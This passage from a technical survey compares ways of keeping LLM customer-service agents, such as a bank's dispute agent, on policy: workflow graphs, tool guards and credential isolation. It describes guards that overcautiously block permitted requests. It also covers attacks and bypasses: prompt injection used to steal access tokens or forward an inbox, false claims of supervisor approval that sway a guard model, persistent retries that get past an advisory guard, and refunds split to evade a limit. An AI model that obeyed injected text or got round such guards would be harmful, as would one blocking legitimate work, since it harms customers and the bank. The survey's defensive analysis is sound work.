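| Referral abuse | 6 (0) | 73–88% | 88.5–95.5% | 7.5–16 |
| Retail | 5 (1) | 27.5–60% | 65–72.5% | 10–45 |
| Telecom | 13 (2) | 25–32.5% | 57.5–92.5% | 30–60 |
| Smart Dispute | 26 (9) | 24–54% | 70–96% | 42–66 |
| Paystub fraud | 25 (5) | 17.6–27.5% | 62.7–82.4% | 35.3–64.7 |

The gains were smallest on referral abuse, a straight line of six steps that the single loop already handled well. They were mostly larger on the deeper graphs, although one model gained 45 points on retail, which has only one decision.

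On the longest Smart Dispute cases, 72% to 77% of single-loop runs, depending on the model, reached the correct outcome without attempting anything forbidden. But no single-loop run completed all the required operations with their prerequisites in place, even though the whole policy was in the prompt. With STAGE, 70% to 91% of runs did. Outcome scores don't capture this difference, which matters to a bank that has to show an auditor what it checked before paying, even if a customer with a correct refund might not care.

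STAGE usually costs more to run, because the model must fill in a structured result at every node and redo any that the coordinator rejects. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a Smart Dispute case cost about 4 cents in a single loop and 21 cents under STAGE, and across all five workflows STAGE cost 5 to 14 times as much as the single loop. With Google's Gemma 4, it cost 0.8 to 1.3 times as much. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the structure. GPT-5.6 Luna under STAGE handled a dispute for under 3 cents and got 96% of cases right on all three runs, so it was both cheaper and better than Haiku in a single loop.

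### Separating the route from the context

STAGE changes at least two things at once. Code chooses the route, and the model sees only a slice of the policy. Luo and colleagues ran two ablations, which remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, and used the same graph in both. In one, the model could choose any node next but still saw only the current node's slice of the policy. In the other, the coordinator still chose the route, but every node received the full policy.

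| Pass^3 | STAGE | Model chooses the route | Full policy at every node | Single loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 45% | 70% | 32.5% |
| Telecom, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Smart Dispute, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 84% | 64% | 54% |
| Smart Dispute, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 34% | 16% | 24% |

Letting the model choose the route lowered scores by 12 to 56 points, and giving every node the full policy lowered them by 22.5 to 74. For both models, the route mattered more on telecom and the context mattered more on Smart Dispute. In every row, the two losses add up to more than STAGE's advantage over the single loop, so the benefit of each part must depend partly on the other. Haiku sometimes did worse with one of the two parts than with neither, but only by a few cases.

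The routing test was harsh because the model could jump to any node in the graph, including ones the policy does not allow next, while seeing only a fragment of that policy. A model choosing among two or three permitted successors would probably lose less performance. The large effect of context also complicates the usual argument for having code choose the next step. Luo and colleagues suggest that the full policy may be too much for inexpensive models to sort through, although their experiment can't confirm this. If they are right, part of the apparent benefit of fixed control comes from shorter instructions.

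*COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) reports a similar experiment at another company, Ant Group, which tested versions of a graph-based system on 85 cases, with the model GLM-5.1 inside Claude Code. The agent alone solved 40%. When software offered only the actions whose prerequisites were met but let the model choose among them, the success rate was 42%. It rose to 71% when a controller took the model through the graph node by node, and to 74% when software also checked each result against the policy. The rise from 42% to 71% is harder to interpret because the controller also limited what the model saw to the current node's task, so the gain combines the two effects that STAGE's ablations separate. Wang and colleagues treat the figures as design evidence rather than causal estimates because the versions came from two different stages of the software.

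*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes further in controlling what each step sees. Every step must declare which earlier results it reads and which new ones it produces. In one of the paper's medical examples, a patient qualifies for complex care with a high risk score *or* a recent acute episode. A model reading the whole text may misread the "or" as "and", or it may rely on the doctor's referral letter, which concerns a different programme. In the compiled version, the graph encodes the "or", and the step that decides on complex care never receives the letter.

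In a test of 25 medical cases run ten times each, the compiled workflow was right all ten times on about 72% of cases, compared with 16% for the same procedure given as plain text. Across 11 workflows, compiling raised average success on single runs from 46–62% to 82–85%, depending on the model. Some tasks hardly benefited. When the agent had to decide whether a mismatch between a company's name and its website was a typing error or a sign of fraud, success stayed below 65% in every compiled run. On warehouse inspection, one model fell from 80% with the text to 50% with the compiled version. Xu and colleagues attribute the weak results on these two tasks to the judgement they require, which a better choice of steps does not supply.

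### Tracking progress from outside

Code can also track the procedure while the model keeps control. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) leaves an ordinary agent to talk to the customer and call the tools. It adds a second model, the *verifier*, which follows the agent's progress through a workflow graph and tells the agent what to do next. As with STAGE, a pipeline writes the graph from the policy in advance. The researchers checked each graph by hand but did not edit it.

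The verifier runs before the agent answers each customer message. It receives the policy, the list of tools, the graph, the conversation, and a stored record of every open request and the node that request has reached. It then works as follows:

1. It compares the conversation with the record, adding new requests, dropping abandoned ones and merging duplicates.
2. For each open request, it starts at the recorded node, or at the graph's entry if the request is new, and judges whether the conversation meets that node's condition. A fact counts only if a tool result confirms it. For consent and preferences, the customer's word is enough.
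3. If the condition holds, it follows the matching edge and judges the next node. It may pass several nodes in this way, and it stops at the first one whose condition does not hold.
4. It turns the action missing at that node into an instruction, and combines the instructions for all open requests. Software puts the combined message into the agent's context before the agent acts.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a seat from New York to Los Angeles, and the agent immediately calls the booking tool. The verifier detects that the agent hasn't identified the customer and returns an instruction to ask for a user ID. On the next turn, it returns an instruction to fetch the customer's details. Later instructions cover the flight search, payment, baggage and a summary for the customer to confirm. The verifier authorises the booking only after these steps.

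This arrangement is much closer to advice than to control. Code stores each request's position and rejects any node that doesn't exist, but a model still judges whether a condition holds. The software also blocks the first unauthorised change to a record after each customer message, but it lets the change through if the agent ignores the correction and immediately tries again.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. Over the full task sets, Pass^4 rose from 46% to 62% on airline, from 59.6% to 61.4% on retail, and from 19.3% to 61.4% on telecom. The retail difference is too small to distinguish from chance. PolicyGuide also outscored a guard that checks only proposed changes to records, but the margin was wide only on telecom.

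They then tested the graph and the verifier separately. One variant put the graph in the agent's own prompt and removed the verifier. Another kept the verifier but gave it the policy as ordinary text instead of a graph. For retail and telecom, they ran these variants on smaller sets of 40 tasks.

| Pass^4 | Agent alone | Graph in the agent's prompt | Verifier with policy text | Verifier with graph |
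|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 48% | 52% | 62% |
| Retail | 57.5% | 35% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Telecom | 25% | 32.5% | 35% | 67.5% |

Giving the agent the graph without outside tracking helped little on airline and telecom tasks and hurt on retail, where nine fewer of the 40 tasks succeeded on every attempt. Kang and colleagues don't explain the drop. The graph's length is an unlikely cause, because the airline graph is 50% larger and did no harm. One guess is that the retail agent followed the graph step by step when the customer's requests called for more flexibility.

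External tracking without the graph also did little for telecom. Using both raised the telecom score from 25% to 67.5%, far more than the two separate gains would suggest. The retail results warrant some caution because PolicyGuide's 15-point lead on these 40 tasks shrinks to 2 points on the full set of 114.

Putting the graph in the prompt made the agent follow the required procedure more often but did not help it solve more problems. Over 160 telecom runs, the agent succeeded 78 times with the graph in its prompt and 79 times without it. It followed the procedure throughout in 63 of the successes with the graph, compared with 28 of those without it. With the full system, 142 runs succeeded, but only 90 of those followed the procedure.

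The tracker caused some of PolicyGuide's 18 failed telecom runs. In ten of the 18, the verifier instructed the agent to transfer the customer to a human, although the policy included a repair. In the other eight, the agent said a transfer was necessary but never made it. The verifier was not due to run again until the customer's next message, so it did not catch the omission in time.

The verifier also adds between 34 and 56 cents per conversation, which is fairly expensive, and makes the whole conversation take more than five times as long. When a customer is waiting in a chat window, the delay may matter more than the money.

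### Policies that prescribe an order

To explain why telecom gained so much, Kang and colleagues sorted every requirement in the three policies by the information needed to check it. Some can be checked from the details of the proposed action alone, such as a two-gigabyte limit on a data top-up. Others need evidence from earlier steps, which the agent can collect in any order. The rest are *order-bound*, meaning the agent must see the outcome of another required action before it acts, and acting in the wrong order is itself a violation.

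Order-bound requirements are rare in airline (2 of 43) and retail (1 of 28), but make up 27 of the 50 requirements in telecom. Most of those 27 come from the technical support manual, where 20 of 21 requirements are order-bound.

To cancel a shop order, for example, the agent must confirm that the order is still pending, get an acceptable reason from the customer, and obtain consent. It can safely ask for the reason before looking up the order, because it can reread the conversation just before cancelling and complete any step it missed.

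Picture messages on a phone need mobile data, which needs a working signal, so the agent has to fix these in order. At each stage it must diagnose a fault, ask the customer to change one setting, and test again before going on. Because customers make these changes on their own phones, the agent may make no tool call that a guard could examine. The agent also has to know which tests it has done since the last change. The model can work this out from the transcript, but it has to do so at every turn, and one mistake can send the customer back to the beginning. If the scaffolding stores the agent's position in the procedure, the model can skip most of that work.

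The results fit this explanation. Replacing the verifier's policy text with a graph added 10 points on airline, 15 on retail and 32.5 on telecom. But three domains are too few to establish a pattern, and telecom had the most room for improvement. STAGE's retail results fit less well, because Pass^3 rose by 10 to 45 points even though the same retail policy prescribes almost no order. STAGE also cuts the policy into slices and uses mostly cheaper models, so its gain on retail may have more to do with context than with sequence. For a bank, the share of order-bound rules in a procedure still seems a useful first indication of whether the procedure needs a tracker, and the bank can count those rules before writing any code.

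### Results in the model's favour

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a whole flowchart in its prompt and with LangGraph showing it one node's instructions at a time. Each version held 200 simulated conversations on each of three topics. With the whole flowchart, the model failed in 11.5% of the conversations about travel booking, 0.5% of those about Zoom technical support and 5% of those about insurance claims. With LangGraph, it failed in 24%, 9% and 17%.

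In the LangGraph version, a model rather than code still chose the route, through an extra call wherever the flowchart branched. The experiment therefore compares a model that routes with the full procedure in view against one that routes while its replies come from separate fragments. The fragmented version did badly, as fragments also did when STAGE's coordinator no longer chose the route. In one travel conversation, the LangGraph agent asked the same question three times before offering any options.

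The findings on context still conflict. Sonnet did well with a complete procedure in its prompt, whereas STAGE's models did much worse when every node contained the full policy. Sonnet is larger than Haiku, and the longest flowchart was only about 4,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often most of a word). The conversations involved no tools, and a model graded them for quality instead of checking what had happened in a database. A second model, GPT-4.1, regraded the conversations and confirmed the advantage on following the procedure, accuracy and consistency, but found almost none in how natural the conversations sounded. A capable model and a good prompt may well be enough for a short procedure that consists mainly of talking, but the paper's title makes a broader claim.

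Lwin and Kumar (2026) tested control more cleanly in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. Their agent translates programs from COBOL, an old business language that many banks still use, into Python. They kept the models, prompts and tools the same and changed only whether code or the model controlled the order of work, the retries and the stopping point.

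Average accuracy across test cases was nearly identical. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it was 96.6% under code and 96.4% under the model. The worst runs were slightly better under code. But the share of runs that produced a program passing every test was 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher under the model for all three models tested, probably because the model could keep repairing a program while any test still failed. Lwin and Kumar emphasise the steadiness of code, but somebody who needs a fully working program might reasonably prefer to let the model choose the next step.

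Giving the model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens as giving it to code. For one group of programs, a successful translation cost over $140 when the model was in control and about $40 when code was. Translation also has a good automatic test of success, which the model can use to detect its mistakes, but a dispute agent has no such test for whether it has judged a claim fairly.

### Who writes the graph

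Four teams, from BMO, Ant Group, Purdue University and the Korean institute KAIST, found that agents followed procedures more reliably when something outside the acting model kept track of the steps. But each team was testing its own system, and researchers seldom publish a new system that performs worse than existing ones. Outsiders also can't repeat the most relevant tests, which used BMO's own disputes and paystubs, because the policies, the cases and the prompts that produced the graphs are private.

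Luo and colleagues chose their models mainly for low cost, and a stronger model might need less help. PolicyGuide's airline results provide some evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72% of the tasks in all four runs by itself and 78% with the verifier, a gain of 6 points compared with 16 for GPT 5.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started about as low as GPT 5.4, gained 20.

STAGE's graphs also came from a more powerful model than the ones that ran them. In a single loop, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to interpret the bank's policy by itself, while under STAGE it worked from an interpretation that Claude Opus 4.8 had prepared and people had approved. Some of the improvement may come from that preparation rather than the coordinator. But a stronger model's preparation can't explain all the gains from using graphs, since GPT 5.4 both wrote and ran PolicyGuide's graphs, and telecom results still improved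 by more than 40 points.

Nobody has properly measured how much work it takes to write a graph. Xu and colleagues report that a model compiled a typical workflow in under five minutes for less than $3, but that excludes the time people need to decide whether the result matches the policy. PolicyGuide's three graphs have between 104 and 158 nodes, and the researchers verified each against its source by hand without reporting how long it took. Luo and colleagues say they have not measured the effort of writing, validating or maintaining theirs. A bank has to repeat the review each time it changes its rules, which is often.

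The review matters because a mistake in the graph affects every case that reaches it. Covenant improved six of its seven groups of tasks but made airline service slightly worse. In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel every reservation that meets a certain condition. The graph could not represent repeating the cancellation, so the agent often cancelled one reservation and stopped. Wang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of agent and model, and 24 did worse on this task with the graph than without it. LangGraph lets developers change a graph while the agent is running, which might help in such a case but makes the route less predictable than a fixed one.

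Code that chooses the next step can also have ordinary bugs, and Salesforce warns developers about one in its own platform. Developers can put a rule for moving to the next part of a workflow in a block that runs after the model replies. But if the model has just used an action whose output goes directly to the customer, the platform exits the loop early and skips that block. The customer sees a normal answer, but the agent doesn't move to the next part. Salesforce advises developers to use the start of the next part for any logic that must run.

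## Deciding whether an action is permitted

A workflow graph can bring the dispute agent to the refund step at the right time, but the model can still choose the wrong card or an amount the bank never owed. The action itself must therefore be checked before it takes effect. The bank can put the policy in the acting model's prompt and rely on that model to check its own actions, or it can have the scaffolding pass each proposed action through a guard.

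### How a guard handles a call

Suppose the model proposes a refund of $84. Its call has *typed* arguments, which means that the tool's definition fixes what kind of value each one takes, such as a number for the amount and a string of digits for the card. A guard at the bank might handle the call as follows:

1. It checks the form of the call and rejects, for example, an amount written as "the full charge".
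2. It finds the rules for the refund tool and puts the actual values into their conditions, such as "the amount is at most 500".
3. It tests the state of the case: whether the customer has passed the identity check, and how much the bank has already refunded on this dispute.
4. It runs the call, refuses it, or holds it for an employee.
5. If it refuses, it returns the reason to the model as the tool's result, so the model can fix the problem instead of guessing.

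The third step is easy to leave out. Without a running total, the model could get a $600 refund past the $500 limit by splitting it in two. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a cumulative sum violation, one of four ways in which a workflow can pass every individual check and still break the policy. A list of approved tools would not help either. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test set in which every violation uses a permitted tool, so a guard has to examine the arguments and the context.

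Some systems prevent badly formed calls instead of rejecting them. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes software that checks a call after the model has written it from software that restricts the model's output as it writes, so that it can only produce a well-formed call. Restricting the output replaces the first step, but the others are still needed because a well-formed call can still refund $84 to the wrong customer.

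### Typed tools and free-form commands

Many agents also have a command line, which lets the model do almost anything a programmer could do by typing. But Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that the scaffolding then receives only a string of text, whatever the action. A dedicated tool gives the scaffolding named values to test, log or show to a person. A file-editing tool can also reject a write if the file has changed since the model last read it, a check that is hard to apply to arbitrary commands.

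*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) shows how awkward it is to check free-form code. One of its rules is meant to catch programs that fetch content from an untrusted website and print it. The rule searches the program's text for a web address outside an approved list and for a command that outputs something. A program that assembled the address from pieces would probably get past it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing data through the program would be more accurate, but consider the simple version good enough as a first safeguard.

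But a typed call is only as informative as the tool's definition. *ToolGuardian* (2026) starts from the observation that tool descriptions can omit capabilities and side effects. If a tool called "look up customer" also resets the customer's password, a guard that checks the call's arguments will approve the reset every time.

Building a dedicated tool for every action would make the command line much less useful, so designers need a way to choose. Anthropic suggests using reversibility. An action that is hard to undo, such as a call to an outside service, is a good candidate for a dedicated tool and perhaps a person's confirmation. This works well for the bank's payments, because the bank may never recover money it has sent, while a poor search wastes only a second and an employee can correct a case note. Designers can also judge each tool's reversibility in advance, without predicting what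 the model will do. But they can misapply this criterion if they consider only changes to records. Reading an account changes nothing, but the bank can't take back a balance that the agent has read out to the wrong caller.

When an agent needs a command line, a second model can check its commands. Claude Code has a mode in which another Claude model judges whether each command is safe. Anthropic says this can reduce the need for dedicated tools, but recommends it only for tasks whose general direction the user trusts. It still sees reasons to use dedicated tools when the stakes are high.

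### Keeping credentials out of reach

A guard on the refund tool can't prevent unauthorized payments if the model can pay by another route. For example, if the agent can write and run programs, and the password for the payment system is stored where those programs run, a program can send the payment without passing through the guard.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this kind of problem in the company's hosted agent service. Code written by Claude originally ran in the same container (an isolated computing environment) as the access tokens, which are credentials for other services. An attacker could hide an instruction in something the agent would read, a technique called *prompt injection*, and only had to get Claude to look at its own environment to obtain the tokens. The attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

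The obvious remedy is to give each token fewer powers. The engineers considered this insufficient because it depends on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and such assumptions become less safe as models improve. They moved the tokens out of reach instead, in two ways:

- For code repositories, the software uses the token to copy the repository while it sets up the container, and configures the connection. The agent can then fetch and submit code without ever handling the token.
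- For other services, the tokens stay in a separate vault. Claude sends its request to an intermediary program, which identifies the session, takes the right token from the vault and makes the call.

Isolation keeps the token away from the agent, so there is no need for a rule that detects attempts to steal it, and no risk of such a rule making a mistake. But isolation doesn't determine whether a particular use of the service is right. An agent that can submit code without seeing the token can still submit bad code, and a dispute agent could still ask the intermediary to refund the wrong person. Isolation and guards work best together, because isolation forces every payment through one route and a guard on that route checks each payment.

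### Languages for the rules

AgentSpec is a small language for writing the rules that a guard applies. Each rule has a *trigger*, a *check* and an *enforcement*. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or tell the model about the violation and have it plan a correction. Wang and colleagues found that testing a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds.

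Researchers tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot with instructions that would cause hazards such as fires and breakages. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. Results were more mixed for programs. The rules flagged 333 programs across 25 kinds of risk, but the researchers inspected these and judged 58 harmless.

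A model can write the rules too, but it can make them too broad or too narrow. OpenAI's o1 turned a vague instruction about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The handwritten rule let the robot pour only onto objects listed as suitable, and it covered 96 dangerous scenarios. Other rules o1 wrote were too narrow, covering only the sensitive files in its examples or missing the danger of heating a kettle full of wine.

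*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from *least privilege*, the principle that an agent should be able to do only what its current task requires. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on the call's arguments. Code checks each call against the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, the model by default receives the reason and a suggestion to try something else.

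Nobody could write a policy by hand for every request, so a model writes one from the user's task and revises it as the agent learns more. An attacker's text could influence a revision, so Progent treats revisions that remove permissions differently from those that add them. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a *narrowing* when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Code checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. If the refund limit drops from $500 to $84, no such call exists, and the change takes effect automatically. If the limit rises from $84 to $500, a $200 refund is such a call, so the change is an *expansion* and needs approval.

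Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy-writing model proposes expanding the policy to allow reading email and posting messages, which requires approval. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy is narrowed to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. Even if the policy-writing model follows the instruction and proposes permission to send email, that would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

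On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. The researchers approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing and the improvement came from the policies the model wrote. The initial policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates were expansions.

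Progent can't stop an attack that needs no extra permission. An agent shopping for a user must be able to buy something, so an attacker can still steer it towards one product among several valid ones. Organisations can add fixed policies that the task-specific rules cannot override, such as the bank's $500 limit. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that such guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules.

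*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, which takes an organisation's existing policy document, written in ordinary language, and compiles it into code for each tool before the agent goes into service. ToolGuard then runs that code before each action. The policy is interpreted once, people can inspect the resulting code, and the same rules apply to every case. Langflow, a product for building agents, offers ToolGuard as a component, and Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* separates generating the code from reusing it in later runs.

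Other systems that use code still rely on a model during the run. *NOMOS* (2026) sorts several of them by this feature. GuardAgent has a model write new checking code for each request. VeriGuard proves in advance that its code meets a formal specification, but a model then matches the agent's data to the code's inputs. If the model passes the original charge where the code expects the refund, the code will check the wrong number even though it meets its specification.

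### Binding and advisory guards

A guard is *binding* if a refused action cannot go ahead whatever the acting model does next, and *advisory* if the model receives a warning but can still proceed. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system with both. Its "intent guards" end the run when a request matches a prohibition, while its "playbooks" insert step-by-step guidance into the agent's planning. The guards take precedence over the playbooks.

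PolicyGuide, the workflow tracker from the previous section, blocks an unauthorised change once and then lets a retry through. To test this protection, Kang and colleagues forced the agent to repeat the blocked change at 13 saved points in airline conversations. The software let through every retry, including all 130 when the agent tried ten times at each point. The pause helps an agent that will correct an honest mistake, but it does little to stop one that persists, perhaps under repeated pressure from a customer or an injected instruction.

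This makes a binding guard the natural choice for a payment limit. But when a binding guard wrongly blocks a legitimate request, the agent can complete it only through a person. An advisory guard does less harm when it is wrong, so it suits rules that are hard to test reliably.

### Guards compared on airline requests

The best evidence on mistaken refusals comes from 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. In 24 of them, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse. In the other 26, the agent should make a change after following the required steps. Kang and colleagues ran GPT 5.4 on each task four times without a guard, with ToolGuard, and with PolicyGuard. PolicyGuard, which they introduced in an earlier paper (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), has a second model read the conversation, the policy and a checklist before every change to a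 record. That model either approves the change or blocks it and explains what to do next.

| Success on a single run | Forbidden requests | Permitted changes | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64% |
| ToolGuard (fixed code) | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| PolicyGuard (second model) | 100% | 44.2% | 71% |
| PolicyGuide (workflow tracker) | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% |

ToolGuard stopped most of the wrongly granted requests but halved the rate at which the agent completed permitted ones, so the agent did worse overall than with no guard. PolicyGuard stopped all of the wrongly granted requests without that loss.

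The ranking changes under Pass^4, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds on all four runs. ToolGuard raised the agent's overall Pass^4 from 46% to 52% because it made refusals more consistent, while the agent completed five of the 26 permitted tasks on all four runs with or without it. The permitted tasks that the agent failed because of the guard were mostly ones it had completed only some of the time. ToolGuard did more harm to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more reliable agent, which completed 13 permitted tasks on all four runs without a guard and five with ToolGuard. Its overall Pass^4 fell from 72% to 58%.

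Kang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the information available. By their count, 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. For example, the agent must get the customer's explicit consent before booking, but the booking call looks the same with or without it. A guard that receives only the call has to give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. They also derive a lower bound on the resulting error. Suppose 80% of identical calls follow a proper confirmation. A guard with the full history could separate the compliant calls from the rest, but one with only the call can do no better than estimate an 80% chance that each is compliant. Its average squared error is then at least 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

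This may not explain ToolGuard's result. The PolicyGuard paper says that ToolGuard's code receives no conversation history, but the same team's later PolicyGuide paper says that it can use that history. A test of PolicyGuard itself doesn't depend on which paper is right. When the researchers removed the dialogue from the second model's input, the agent failed all 104 runs on permitted tasks. When the second model received the dialogue and the written policy but no checklist, the agent succeeded on 26%.

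That 26% is also well below the 43.3% that the agent achieved with no guard, so a model-based check can obstruct legitimate work too. With the checklist but not the policy text, the figure was 28.8%. Only using both together avoided the loss. The policy text helped the second model recognise which checklist items did not apply.

How a guard refuses an action may also matter. ToolGuard returns a fixed error, while PolicyGuard names the missing step and can use details from the conversation. On permitted tasks, ToolGuard added about 5.8 messages to a conversation and PolicyGuard about 3.8. ToolGuard blocked 74% of the changes GPT 5.4 proposed, and PolicyGuard blocked 44%.

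Having GPT 5.4 review its own calls raised its Pass^4 from 46% to 50%, while the separate check, using the same policy and checklist, raised it to 58%.

Customers can persuade a second model, unlike code, because it reads text that they can write. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the agent with PolicyGuard handled 87.5% of forbidden tasks correctly on all four runs, down from 100% but still better than the 75% without a guard. A bank might therefore use code to enforce the payment limit, where such a claim should make no difference, and a model to judge whether the customer agreed to the refund.

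The comparison is small, and the team that ran it also built PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide. Code guards also don't always obstruct agents this much. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote the policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. When the guard returned the violated rule and a hint, task success did not change significantly. The drop to zero was guaranteed, because the policy that blocks the calls also defines which ones are forbidden. But the task success result shows that fixed code need not halve an agent's useful work.

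In 225 runs reported in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), moving from the loosest of five rule sets to the strictest raised the share of violations prevented from 0% to 68% but cut task success from 36% to 7%. The runs replayed recorded tool calls with injected faults, so the results are probably weak evidence of how well a live model would recover from a refusal.

### When a strict guard is worth its cost

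Whether ToolGuard's result is good depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often customers ask for forbidden things. The calculation below illustrates this with the single-run airline figures and does not come from the papers.

Let *q* be the share of requests that the policy forbids, *W* the cost of wrongly granting one, and *F* the cost of failing to complete a permitted change. For every forbidden request, the static guard prevents 0.969 − 0.865 = 0.104 mistakes. For every permitted one, it loses 0.433 − 0.212 = 0.221 completions. It is worth having if

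0.104 × *q* × *W* > 0.221 × (1 − *q*) × *F*

or, rearranged,

*W* / *F* > 2.125 × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

| Share of requests that the policy forbids | How many times costlier a wrongly allowed action must be |
|---|---|
| 48% (the benchmark's mix) | 2.3 |
| 20% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 40 |
| 1% | 210 |

The benchmark contains so many forbidden requests because it tests refusals. Most customers of a real bank presumably ask for things they are entitled to, so the lower rows are probably closer to what the bank would encounter.

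Suppose that 5% of refund requests are forbidden and that a failed legitimate refund costs the bank $8 of an employee's time. The guard then saves money only if a wrong refund costs more than about $320. If a wrong refund costs its full amount, the bank should use the guard on a $600 dispute but not on an $84 one. Whether the guard is worth using therefore depends on the size of the payment, even when its error rates stay the same.

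The ratio of 2.125 is uncertain because it rests on only 10 more correct runs out of 96 on forbidden requests and 23 fewer out of 104 on permitted ones. It also changes with the model, the policy and the quality of the refusals. If a guard doesn't reduce completions, as may have been true of LeanGuard, it is worth having whenever it prevents any forbidden action, leaving aside the expense of building and running it. A bank can estimate its own ratio by running past cases with and without the guard.

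### Where a check has to fire

A guard that judges every call correctly can still run too late. Kang and colleagues prove a theorem about this in the PolicyGuide paper, using what they call *intervention coverage*.

The theorem applies to a perfect, binding guard that has the whole history of the case. A partly finished case is valid if the agent could still complete it in line with the procedure. A *first deviation* is the agent's action that makes this impossible. According to the theorem, the guard keeps every case valid if and only if it runs before every first deviation that can occur.

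If the guard runs before every possible deviation, the case stays valid, because each action either leaves it valid or is blocked. If the guard does not run before one of these deviations, the agent can commit it, and refusing later actions will not make the earlier steps correct.

Suppose the bank must warn customers about the penalties for false claims before it takes their statements. A guard on the refund tool can detect from the transcript that the agent gave no warning and block the refund, but the customer has already given the statement, so a warning would come too late. If the agent had only forgotten to check that the charge had cleared, it could still check after the guard blocked the refund.

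Some deviations involve no tool call. For example, an agent can promise a refund in the chat, and the customer may rely on that promise whether or not the payment later goes through. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyGuard does not check such promises, because it runs only when the agent proposes to change a record.

The telecom tasks, where customers make many of the changes on their own phones, show the same limitation. PolicyGuard raised Pass^4 only from 19.3% to 20.2%, although it helped considerably on airline requests. In a smaller set of 160 telecom runs, the agent both solved the problem and followed the procedure in 13% of runs with PolicyGuard and 17.5% without it.

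PolicyGuide covers more of these deviations because it runs before each reply to the customer. But the agent can take several actions between two messages, and the model that checks the workflow can be wrong, so Kang and colleagues claim no guarantee for PolicyGuide itself.

A bank can apply the theorem without building a perfect guard. For each rule, it can find the earliest action that could break the rule beyond repair and put the check before that action. For limits on amounts and recipients, that action is the payment, so a guard on one typed tool is enough. For rules about what the agent tells customers, the check has to run before each message goes out. For rules about the order of steps, it may be simpler to let code choose the next step.

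## Deciding what the model sees and remembers

A guard can block a bad refund, but the model uses the text in its context window to decide what to propose. If the hotel's refund from last week is missing from that text, the dispute agent may well propose a second refund, however carefully it reasons. The scaffolding assembles the text anew for every call, so whoever chooses what goes into it influences every later decision, including the ones the bank has left to the model.

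The choice involves five duties, and most agents split them between the two owners.

| Duty | Left to the model | Fixed in the scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Select material | The model opens the documents it thinks it needs | Code supplies set documents for each step |
| Filter tool results | The model writes a program that keeps the useful part | The tool returns everything, or a fixed selection |
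| Shorten old turns | The model decides when to compact and which part | Code compacts at a set length by a set recipe |
| Store facts | The model writes notes to files | Code keeps named variables and records |
| Keep rules in view | The model carries the rules over into its summaries | Code reinserts the rules at every call |

### Selecting and filtering

A bank has too many policies to put them all in one prompt. Anthropic's "skills" let the model choose which instructions to read. The prompt contains a short description of each set, and the model opens the full text when a task seems to need it. This works for any number of documents, but the model has to recognise from a description that a document is relevant. If people know in advance what each step requires, code can select the material instead. STAGE does this, and its scores fell sharply when every node received the full policy.

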